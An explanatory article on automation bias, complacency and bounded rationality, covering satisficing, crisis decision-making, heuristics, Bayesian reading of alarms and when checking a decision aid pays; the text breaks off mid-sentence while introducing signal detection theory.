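# Automation bias and bounded rationality in high-stakes decisions

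## The person, the machine and the decision

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. Both arise because people cannot check everything. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon called this condition bounded rationality, in which people decide as well as limited time, information and computing power allow but don't necessarily find the best option. One way they do this is satisficing, or searching only until an option is good enough, and to a busy person the machine's answer often looks good enough.

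The machines in question are decision aids. A decision aid gives a person an alarm, a classification, a forecast or a recommendation, and leaves the decision to the person. A smoke detector is a decision aid, and so is software that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray. The basic arrangement has four steps:

1. The machine reads data from a sensor, a database or a keyboard.
2. It produces an output. Silence counts as an output, because people usually take a silent alarm to mean that nothing is wrong.
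3. A person sees the output and perhaps other evidence, such as a second instrument or the view through a windscreen.
4. The person acts, or leaves things as they are.

Errors can arise at any point between the machine's data and the person's decision. A satellite navigation unit may have an outdated map, or it may choose a poor route despite an accurate one. The driver may watch the screen and miss the road sign, or she may see the sign but believe the screen and drive on. How much she can correct depends on what else she can see, and if she has only the machine's output, she can't check it.

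### From Fitts's list to present-day AI

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air-traffic control that included eleven statements about which tasks suit people and which suit machines, now known as the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them in full. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast and with great force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, including computation, and doing many things at once. The report also warned that people make poor monitors during long quiet periods, and proposed that machines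 monitor people instead. By the 1990s cockpits were heavily automated, and aviation researchers were using simulators to test what crews did when the automation failed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, a psychologist and an engineer at Honeywell, gave the field the terms "misuse", for over-reliance on automation, and "disuse", for neglecting it. Researchers later raised the same concerns about AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) refers to hundreds of incidents in which organisations had deployed AI, algorithms and autonomous systems without adequate training, clear communication about their limits, or policies for their use. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, two academics at the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" in February 2026 for a person's adoption of an AI system's judgement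 as their own.

Researchers still argue about the list. Read literally, it recommends automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to people. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a rough theory that captures the main regularity of automation, namely that people automate a function when a machine outperforms them at it. Critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods reject the assumption that people and computers have fixed strengths. On their view, a computer that takes over a task changes what the people around it are good and bad at, often in ways nobody planned. Automation bias fits that description rather well, since people can over-trust an alarm only once it has been installed. The list has also aged, because present-day AI systems find patterns and offer judgements, which the 1951 list counted among the human strengths (though its compilers added that they could not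 foresee what machines people would build). A person reviewing such a system's output may therefore have to use their own judgement to check the system's, which is harder than checking a sum.

### Four possible outcomes

Once the machine has produced an output, it is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or does not.

| | The person follows the output | The person does not follow it |
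|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Good result | Error. It counts as algorithm aversion if following the machine would give better results over cases of this kind |
| **The machine is wrong** | Error. It counts as automation bias if the person gave the output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence justified | The person avoids the machine's error, though their own answer may still be wrong |

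Reliance means letting the machine's output determine what one does. It is calibrated when it matches how accurate the machine is in the case at hand, rather than on average. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 90 cases out of 100. Someone who always follows it gets 90 right. A second person, knowing the machine is 90% accurate, follows it in 90 cases and rejects its answer in ten cases picked at random. On average nine of those ten rejected answers were correct, so this person gets 82 right (81 correct answers followed and one wrong answer rejected). A third person can tell which ten answers are wrong, rejects only those, and gets all 100 right.

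The second person follows the machine exactly as often as the machine is right, and does worst. Knowing where the machine fails helps the third person. A driver, for example, might know that her satellite navigation is reliable on motorways but poor around new housing estates. Without such knowledge, following the machine every time can be the better policy, even though it guarantees some errors.

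### Errors of commission, errors of omission, and complacency

A commission error is acting on a wrong output despite available evidence against it. The standard everyday example, which The Straits Times also uses, is a driver who follows satellite navigation into a plainly visible river.

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, the driver of a tall van has a navigation unit that usually warns him of low bridges, but one bridge is missing from its database. When no warning comes, he drives past the height sign and hits the bridge. The unit did not tell him to keep going, but he treated the lack of a warning as evidence that the route was safe, which is why an omission error belongs in the same cell of the table as a commission error.

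Complacency is checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Kahn and colleagues give an example from 2016, when Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tried out the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. A few weeks later, another driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. He over-relied on the system's steering and under-relied on its warnings during the same drive.

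Researchers define automation bias and complacency differently. Kahn and colleagues treat omission and commission errors as two forms of automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues instead connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and proposes a single model based on attention. According to the review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated task for a person's attention.

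Complacency is a habit, and it may cause no harm for years if the machine happens to be right. An omission error is a single event, which even a careful person can commit because sensible checking still leaves some moments unchecked. Whether someone checks too little depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. Hardly anyone needs to verify every suggestion from a spell-checker, but a pharmacist who checked a dosing program as rarely would be complacent.

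### Why a wrong turn does not prove bias

A driver in an unfamiliar city at night follows her satellite navigation to a bridge that closed an hour earlier. She saw no sign on the way, and she had good reason to trust the unit because it had been right on every previous trip. Although she followed a wrong output, it is hard to say what she should have done differently, since stopping to verify every turn would have delayed her more than the occasional detour.

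Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to "overly rely" on an automated system. To show that somebody relied too much, an observer has to know how accurate the machine had been in similar cases, what other evidence was available, and how hard it would have been to check. The outcome alone doesn't establish any of this. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. That figure is alarming for safety, but whether it shows bias depends on what the participants had already experienced in the car and what the experimenters had told them to expect.

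The British Post Office scandal is a clearer case, because there was plenty of contrary evidence. A faulty accounting system showed money missing from branch accounts, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran the branches. Part of the contrary evidence was the base rate, meaning how often an event occurs in general. Embezzlement by hundreds of postmasters was far less likely than a software fault. Kahn and colleagues conclude that automation bias played a significant role, though they also quote a researcher who blames a gross failure of management. Both explanations can be true. Managers who do not want to hear that their system is faulty have a motive to trust its output, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that motive from honest over-reliance.

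### In the loop and on the loop

So far the machine has only advised, but some systems can also carry out the action, and then the person's role matters. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, like software that proposes a payment and waits for a signature. A system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it, like software that sends the payment after sixty seconds unless a clerk cancels it.

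If the person does nothing, a machine with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead, so a clerk who is answering the telephone has in effect approved the action. In practice the difference can be small, because a person who approves hundreds of proposals an hour, with a few seconds for each, can formally refuse but has very little opportunity to form a view. The Straits Times raises this worry about military targeting, where software has cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds.

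Formal approval also affects who takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish has called the human in such a system a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If the designers gave the operator no time and no independent evidence, blaming the operator does not fix the cause of the malfunction.

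### What counts as a crisis

Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis more narrowly than everyday speech does, as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, restricts the time they have to respond before the situation changes, and surprises them by occurring. He hypothesized that people make decisions substantially differently when all three conditions are present than when only one or two are.

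Hermann treated the traits as three scales and drew them as the edges of a cube, with a type of situation at each of its eight corners. The North Korean attack of June 1950 combined high threat, little time and surprise. President Truman first met his advisers about it on a Sunday evening and committed American ground forces by the following Friday. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 also brought a grave threat and little time, but the Americans had expected it. General Clay had proposed an airlift in early April, so when the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June he could call for one to start the next day. In February 1947 Britain surprised Washington with the news that it could no longer finance Greece. The threat was again high, but there was time to respond, and the fifteen weeks that followed led to the Marshall Plan.

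Hermann expected people in a true crisis to skip normal procedures, to have little fresh information, and to fall back on incomplete analogies with earlier events or on what they already thought of the adversary. He also expected them to under-react or over-react more than in other situations. He presented these as hypotheses drawn from foreign policy. He added that decisions depend on the situation as the decision-makers perceive it. A crew that has ten minutes but believes it has two will decide as if it had two.

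Later writers have changed the third trait. In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and 't Hart (2007) use a definition that keeps the serious threat and the time pressure but replaces surprise with highly uncertain circumstances. If a general staff had long expected an attack but the first reports of it were confused, the attack would be a crisis under this definition but not under Hermann's.

A decision aid that delivers an assessment in seconds is useful in a crisis, when time is short and information scarce, but surprise can make it less reliable. Its designers built and tested it on events they could anticipate, so its record of accuracy may be a poor guide in a situation nobody expected. The people who would have to notice this have little time to do so, and they may have to judge the machine more than once. *Crisis Management* (2014) describes how researchers often break a crisis into "occasions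 for decision", separate moments at which those in authority must choose. If they accept a wrong output at the first of these, it can shape how they read the evidence at the next.

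## Deciding with limited time, information and attention

People in a crisis have too little time to examine every option, but Herbert Simon first noticed the problem in routine administration. In 1934–35 he studied how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed together. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the programme's aims, yet kept quarrelling over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have compared what one more dollar would achieve in each activity, but nobody could measure that. One of them saw a playground as green space in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance.

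### What full optimisation demands

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), and again in the lecture, Simon spelled out what economists were assuming about people. Someone who wanted to be sure of making the best choice would have to:

1. know all the options;
2. know what each option would lead to, or at least the probability of every outcome;
3. put a value on each of those outcomes, which leaves no room for unforeseen consequences;
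4. rank all the outcomes on one scale, even when they differ in kind, as the salary and the climate of two jobs do.

Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. In chess, for example, he estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Checking them all at a billion a second would take some 32 million years.

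Chess players look for a good move and don't try to find the best one. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. He picked out positions that were clearly won, looked for a move that might lead to one, and then considered the opponent's replies to that move. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each case. (Two positions are not much of a test, and he called the estimate rough.)

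The method works because it requires less of the player. She sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one after another, and takes the first satisfactory one. If the outcomes differ in kind, she can set a limit for each, such as a minimum salary and a maximum commute, and does not have to decide how much money a minute of commuting is worth. Simon called the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the aspiration level. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, although a persistent person may look for new options before lowering her standard. He later named the procedure satisficing.

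A companion paper from 1956 dealt with the environment in which choices are made. In a passage of his autobiography, which Collins reproduces in *Simon’s Models of My Life*, Simon says the paper showed how simple choice mechanisms could keep an organism alive in an uncertain environment, even when it had several needs it could not trade off against each other. He compared this with natural selection, in which survivors need only be fitter than their competitors.

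Computers do not remove the problem. In the lecture, Simon said that people can satisfice by finding either the best solution to a simplified version of the problem or an acceptable solution to a more realistic version. He had used the first approach when he helped design a rule for scheduling factory production. He and his colleagues assumed that all costs followed quadratic curves, which made the best schedule easy to compute. The schedule was optimal under that assumption but at most satisfactory for a real factory. Similarly, a recommendation that a decision aid labels "optimal" may be optimal only for a simplified version of the real problem.

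### How good is good enough?

Suppose that each option is worth between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely. The supply of options is unlimited, and a searcher loses c points each time she looks at one. She stops at the first option worth at least a points. How high should she set a?

Each look succeeds with probability (100 − a)/100, so on average she needs 100/(100 − a) looks. The option she accepts lies somewhere between a and 100, and is worth (100 + a)/2 on average. Her expected result is therefore

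(100 + a)/2 − 100c/(100 − a).

To find the best threshold, imagine that she holds an option worth exactly a and wonders whether to look once more. The next option is better with probability (100 − a)/100, and if it is better, it is better by (100 − a)/2 on average. Another look is thus worth (100 − a)²/200 and costs c. She should be indifferent when the two are equal, which gives

a = 100 − √(200c).

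| Cost of each look | Best threshold | Average number of looks | Average value of accepted option | Average cost of search | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The net result equals the threshold in every row. Simon derived the same relation in an appendix about a man selling his house. On any day, the lowest offer the man should accept is the amount he can expect to get by waiting.

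When looking is expensive, then, a lower standard is the rational one. A searcher who insists on 90 when each look costs 8 nets only 15 points on average. She would do better to take the first option she sees, whatever it is, which nets 42. The opposite mistake is milder here: someone who settles for 60 when a look costs only 0.5 nets about 79 instead of 90. In an emergency the cost of a look is whatever harm another minute of delay does, so a commander who accepts a mediocre plan quickly may be deciding well. (Acute stress can also change how people search, which is a separate matter.)

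To use the formula, the searcher has to know the cost of looking and the whole range of options she might meet. The economist George Stigler published an influential theory of this kind in 1961, and Simon objected that it required people to estimate the costs and benefits of searching in situations already too complicated for them. Simon's house-seller uses a cruder method. He starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts until he gets an offer he accepts. This works fairly well for houses because the offers keep coming, but someone who has to respond to a single warning has no such series to learn from.

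### Are shortcuts mistakes?

Psychologists call rules of thumb like these heuristics, and they have long disagreed about how well heuristics serve people.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman concentrated on the failures of heuristics, writing in 1974 that heuristics are generally useful but sometimes cause "severe and systematic errors". A systematic error pushes many people in the same direction, so asking more people does not cancel it out. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, describe one such error, anchoring, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Researchers ask some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and ask others the same about $30,000. Everybody then estimates the average price. The two groups' estimates can be expected to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two numbers, because people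 think of a Mercedes when they hear the high number and a Volkswagen when they hear the low one. In *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, Van Rooy (2024) suggests that a policymaker may anchor in the same way on the first option a machine presents, though he offers this as an illustration and did not test it.

People also often fail to check their intuitive answers. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. Quickly adding the two prices shows that this is wrong, because the total would be $1.20 (the right answer is 5 cents). Yet about half the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton gave a wrong intuitive answer, and about 90% did at somewhat less selective ones.

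*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports survey experiments in which 2,957 American adults chose between continuing a ground war against Iran and ending it with a nuclear strike. Some respondents who rejected a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians accepted it once they also saw an option that would kill 2 million. An extra option that a fully rational person considers worse than the others should not change her choice. The respondents were members of the public answering a questionnaire, so the result may not apply to political leaders.

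The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that departing from a formal standard is not automatically a mistake. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) treat rationality as a fit between the mind and its environment, so nobody can judge a heuristic without saying where people use it. Gigerenzer also has a statistical argument for ignoring information. Apart from noise that no method can remove, an estimate's expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. Bias is how far the estimates miss on average, and variance is how much they would change if the person had seen different data. Wheeler (2024), in *Supplement to Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the two with shots at a target. Shots clustered tightly in the wrong place have high bias and low variance, while shots scattered all around the bullseye have low bias and high variance.

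Suppose a dispatcher wants to estimate how long ambulances take on average to reach a new suburb. The true average is 12 minutes, and individual trips vary around it with a standard deviation of 8. If she ignores the local trips and uses the city-wide average of 15 minutes, her estimate is always 3 minutes too high, for a squared error of 9. If she averages the local trips instead, her estimate has no bias, so its expected squared error is just its variance, which is 64/4 = 16 after four trips and 64/16 = 4 after sixteen. The city-wide figure is therefore the more accurate estimate, on average, after four trips but not after sixteen. Ignoring evidence can thus improve an estimate when evidence is scarce. This example doesn't show that people ignore the right evidence, and the dispatcher can't easily tell when to switch methods.

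The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths take a third position, resource rationality. They score a way of thinking by the expected value of the choice it leads to, minus a penalty for the time and effort the thinking is expected to take. The best heuristic is the one that scores highest among those a human brain can run. The formula for the stopping example has the same form, with looks in place of thoughts. On this view, some biases are worth accepting because removing them would take too much effort. For example, a person who adjusts a first guess step by step, with effort at each step, should stop before she has removed all the error, so her answer will stay too close to the first guess.

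Simon's objection to Stigler applies here too, since people seldom know what another minute of thought is worth. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a related difficulty in 1967, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Standard theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the prize isn't worth the effort. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that this would lead to paradox. One worry is that deciding how long to think also takes thought. Defenders can reply that people needn't do the calculation, because experience or evolution may already have given them suitable habits. That is a fair answer, but it lets researchers explain almost any blunder by supposing that avoiding it would have taken too much effort, unless they measure that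 effort independently.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as an error. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone in Kahneman's tradition sees a wrong answer that a few seconds of checking would have caught. A follower of Gigerenzer might ask how often such misleading problems come up in everyday life. A resource-rational theorist would point out that the students had little to gain by checking, and would expect fewer errors if a lot of money depended on the answer. If people kept making the mistake at high stakes, that explanation would be much weaker. The first view suggests training people out of the shortcut, the second suggests changing the environment so that the shortcut works, and the third suggests making checking easier.

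### How fire commanders choose

Klein began with people who have no time to compare options. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, expecting to find that they narrowed the choice to two options and compared those. In fact the commanders usually thought of only one. Klein called the process recognition-primed decision making:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, and a plausible action comes to mind.
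2. He imagines carrying it out and looks for where it would go wrong.
3. If it seems to work, he does it. If it has a flaw, he modifies it.
4. If he can't easily fix it, he turns to the next most plausible action and repeats the test.

This is satisficing, since he takes the first acceptable option. In the stopping example the options came in random order, but here a good one tends to come first, because he has spent more than a decade fighting real fires and imagining others. Researchers had found something similar in chess masters, who by one estimate can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight.

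Klein's field measures success generously, however. Kahneman and Klein explain that its researchers mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their history of good outcomes. Kahneman's tradition compares people's judgments with those that make the best possible use of the available information, so a commander who is excellent by the first standard could still fall short by the second.

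Recognition can also go wrong when a new danger resembles a familiar one. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, discuss the 2013 fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas. The firefighters saw what looked like an ordinary building fire and attacked it as one. Ammonium nitrate in the depot then exploded and killed several of them. Kern and colleagues write in one place that the crews had been told of large quantities of ammonium nitrate, but in another that this information was not readily available. The crews may therefore have had the decisive fact without connecting it with an explosion, or they may have lacked it, in which case even skilled firefighters could not have learned it from watching the fire.

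### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent his career documenting bad intuitions and Klein had spent his documenting good ones. They expected to disagree when they compared notes, and found that they mostly didn't. Both accepted Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory. From this they drew two conditions for trusting it:

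- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care satisfy both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. They could not at first explain how, but careful interviews identified the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. People who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. Long-term political forecasting also fails it, and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

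Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches appeared to be right.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because a lucky guess and a trained perception feel the same to the person who has them. The conditions may also hold for only some of the tasks in a job. An auditor who is expert at checking accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at spotting fraud.

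Rare crises often fail both conditions. No officer has experienced enough real nuclear attacks to learn what the first minutes of one look like. Feedback is scarce and hard to interpret. If a government stands firm and its adversary backs down, the government may never find out whether firmness worked or the adversary had been bluffing. Exercises provide practice, but only with the cues that the scriptwriter thought of.

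The first condition can sometimes be met. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker because both are uncertain but regular enough for better moves to improve the odds. A commander could in principle learn those regularities if the situation occurred frequently enough, which suggests that lack of practice is often the bigger obstacle. An expert may also notice that a case fits no familiar pattern, which is useful even when she doesn't know what to do next.

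Statistical algorithms have a similar weakness. They can beat human judges when cues are faint, because they detect weak patterns and apply them consistently. But Kahneman and Klein note that building an algorithm requires a body of similar cases and some assurance that conditions will not change and make it obsolete. Both may be missing in a rare crisis.

### The machine's answer as a shortcut

A decision aid often gives a person an answer before she has looked at anything else, and with almost no effort on her part. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed that people use such an answer as a heuristic, in place of seeking out and weighing information themselves. Kahneman and Klein use "automation bias" more loosely, to describe operators becoming passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge, which is closer to complacency. Mosier and Skitka's idea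 also covers someone who is alert and working hard but stops looking because she seems to have found what she needs.

Unlike the searcher in the stopping example, a person using a decision aid sees how good an answer appears, not what it is really worth. If each further look deducts 8 points, her standard is 60, so she will stop at an answer that appears to be worth 70 even if it is really worth 20. If each look deducted half a point, her standard would be 90 and she would keep searching.

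Taking the shortcut can be sensible, depending on how accurate the machine is and how much time and effort checking would take. But the fire commander, who also takes a shortcut, tests his first idea by imagining how it would play out, which he can do because he knows fires. Someone who receives a recommendation in an unfamiliar crisis may not know enough to imagine how it could fail. If she regularly accepts the machine's answer without checking, she also gets little practice in judging it, because she doesn't find out how often the second instrument would have disagreed.

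## When following the machine is the rational choice

A person who accepts the machine's answer and stops looking may be making a mistake, or she may be using her attention where it does the most good. This depends on what she should have believed given the output, whether checking was worth the time and effort, and how much weight her own judgement deserved compared with the machine's. In simple cases, an observer can calculate all three.

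### What an alarm means

Suppose a warning system sounds during 99% of attacks and during 1% of periods without one. Attacks occur in one period in 10,000. If the alarm sounds, how likely is it that an attack has begun?

The chance of an attack given an alarm is just under 1%. Out of a million periods, 100 contain an attack, and the alarm sounds in 99 of them. It also sounds in 1% of the 999,900 peaceful periods, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms therefore occur during an attack. This probability is easy to confuse with the chance of an alarm given an attack, which is 99%.

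Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Here the ratio is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. The odds of an attack were 1 to 9,999 before the alarm, so after it they are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101.

An operator who thinks a warning is probably false is thus using the machine's accuracy correctly. She should still take a precaution that means a loss of 1 unit if it would prevent a loss of 1,000 in a real attack, because a 1% chance of attack gives it an expected benefit of about 10. That chance is far too low to justify returning fire.

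A crisis can change the base rate. If tension makes attacks a hundred times more likely, so that an attack occurs in one period out of 100, the same alarm has a 50% chance of being real. But a crisis may also bring unusual flights and jamming, and if these raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%, that chance drops to about 9%. The operator will probably notice the tension, but she may have no way to measure the false-alarm rate.

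### What silence means

In the same million periods, the system stays silent 989,902 times and misses one attack. About one in a million of its silences is wrong, compared with 99 in 100 of its alarms. Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineer at Tel Aviv University, calls a person's response to alarms compliance and their trust in silence reliance (a narrower use of the word than the one here). Too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance to omission errors, so a single measure of how far someone "trusts the machine" can hide either problem.

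If designers fear a missed attack more than a false alarm, they set the alarm threshold low, which makes an alarm less trustworthy and the absence of one more so.

Laboratory tasks can hide the difference in reliability between a system's alarms and its all-clear signals. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which half of the products were faulty and the better of two alarm systems was right 90% of the time, whether it showed red for a fault or green for none. If only one product in 100 were faulty, the same system's red signal would be right about 8% of the time and its green signal 99.9% of the time. People who learned to treat the two signals alike in the experiment would have to unlearn that habit where faults are rare.

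### Two alarms and one sensor

A second alarm of the same quality, with errors independent of the first one's, multiplies the odds by 99 again, raising them from 1:101 to 99:101, or a probability of about 50%. A third such alarm would raise the probability to 99%.

Now suppose the second alarm is only another display fed by the same sensor. A false reading from the sensor lights up both displays. The second display shows that the first one isn't broken, but it adds no evidence of an attack, so the probability of an attack stays at 1%.

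Real systems often lie between these extremes. The table assumes that some of each system's false alarms have a common cause that sets off both systems, and that the remaining errors are independent.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Probability of an attack when both alarms sound |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One in ten | 8% |
| Half | 2% |
| All | 1% |

A second warning system loses most of its benefit if even a small share of its false alarms has the same cause as the first system's. Suppose each system gives a false alarm in one peaceful period out of 100. If the false alarms are independent, both systems give one in the same period only once in 10,000 periods. If a shared fault causes a tenth of each system's false alarms, that fault sets off both in one period out of 1,000.

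Two systems with separate sensors are still not fully independent if they run the same software or draw on the same intelligence report. The same is true of two AI models that learned from the same data, and of a colleague who hears about the first alarm before she reads the second instrument. An operator who counts confirmations without asking where they come from can become nearly certain from a single faulty reading.

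### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the machine's error rate, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss from acting on an uncorrected error, and c the cost of the check. On average a check saves p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose an uncaught error causes a loss of 1,000 (L), a check catches 80% of errors (d), and the effort of each check is equivalent to a loss of 5 (c). Checking is then worthwhile only if the machine's error rate (p) is above 0.625%. If an operator has learned that the machine errs in 0.1% of cases, each check would prevent an average loss of only 0.8, which is less than the effort it takes. Her decision to stop checking is therefore rational and not a sign of complacency.

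Now suppose a crisis raises p to 10% and she doesn't notice. A check would save an expected 80, minus 5 for the check itself, so she forgoes 75 on average each time she doesn't check. She is acting exactly as she did the day before, but not checking is now a mistake, and nothing on her screen shows that.

She has also given up the checks that might have revealed the new error rate. She could keep verifying one decision in 20 as a precaution. At the new rate, each check has an 8% chance of finding an error, so she would need 12.5 checks on average to find the first one, or 250 decisions. That may be good enough for a machine that slowly gets worse over thousands of routine cases. In a crisis with four or five decisions, it is almost useless, and she would do better to watch for signs that the situation is new.

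Learning the error rate also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.625%, the officer needs about 480 verified cases with no errors. A bank clerk who reviews payments might collect that many in a week, but no officer will see 480 real missile attacks.

The other terms can also change in a crisis. If L rises tenfold, the threshold falls to 0.0625%, and the operator whose machine is wrong 0.1% of the time should start checking again. If the harm from delay also rises tenfold, the threshold returns to its original value. Shared sources of error reduce d, because a check against the same data will rarely find the fault. At d = 0.02, checking is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The Cognitive Dynamics Lab, which has built a simulation of this kind of choice, adds the pace of the person's main task as a factor. If that task is slow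 anyway, a quick check sets the person back relatively little, so more checking is optimal.

The rule leaves out the chance that a person who checks will reject a correct answer. If she does so in 1% of her checks, and the loss from each such mistake equals that from a missed error, each check of a nearly perfect machine adds an expected loss of about 10, twice the stated cost of checking.

Economists have studied a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) asked why people were unprepared for the global financial crisis, the European debt crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In their model, people plan for different contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information. It predicts that they will be unprepared for a situation that is improbable, that calls for actions unrelated to those of normal times, and in which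 each person has more reason to act in a certain way when others do. An operator whose machine fails in a crisis faces at least the first two conditions. Her lack of preparation could therefore result from a sensible use of attention, although a theoretical model can't show that it does in any particular case.

### Moray's objection

If the best policy is to check rarely, a missed fault doesn't prove that anyone checked too little. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray used this point to criticize research on complacency. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for air-safety professionals, wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when the real problem may be "poor systems design".

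If a warning lamp lights up for ten seconds when a fault occurs, and an operator with other instruments to read divides her attention best by glancing at the lamp once every 40 seconds, she will see one fault in four. An experimenter who counts only the operator's misses will report that she overlooked three-quarters of the faults, yet she could not have monitored the whole panel any better. Moray demanded that researchers first work out the optimal schedule of looking and then compare the operator with it. He called an operator who looks less often than that complacent, one who looks more often sceptical, and one who follows the optimal schedule "eutactic".

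*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation in which participants handle several tasks while a machine performs another, and it rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention among these tasks. The researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they should have, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency that grew out of increasing trust should have made them less efficient, so the researchers concluded that it did not fit the data.

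In this model, the optimal schedule does not depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas under the checking rule, the error rate can determine whether the operator should check at all. Both may be right for different tasks, but researchers who use different models of the optimum may judge the same operator differently. Moray's objection makes the accusation testable, but the test is still difficult.

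Other work explains the behaviour but leaves his question open. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces several standard findings in a computer simulation, including the basic complacency effect and the influence of varying reliability. The simulation may help explain how people come to miss things, but it doesn't show whether they were looking less than they should have.

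Accident investigators face the same difficulty with less data. According to Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones of LR Scandpower proposed in 2012 that they stop using the label "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and tolerated it. In terms of the checking rule, the first person underestimates p and the second accepts the expected loss. In a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, a railway team had already walked back from their work site once with trains running and assumed that they could do it again after lunch. The whole team agreed that complacency had been a factor. But one uneventful walk is almost no evidence about a danger that materialises once in a thousand walks, so they seem to have misjudged the evidence, a mistake that the word "complacency" doesn't identify.

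### How two judgements should combine

Operators often form their own judgment, which they must then combine with the machine's output. Signal detection theory describes how well the operator and the machine can each tell two states of the world apart.

The theory assumes that every case gives the observer some amount of evidence, such as how dark a patch on an X-ray looks. The amount varies, but it tends to be higher when the thing she is looking for (the signal) is present. Plotted on a graph, the cases with and without a signal form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). She says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called her criterion. If she lowers it, she misses fewer signals and raises more false alarms, but her sensitivity stays the same.

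Researchers calculate d′ from her hit rate H, the share of signals she detects, and her false-alarm rate F:

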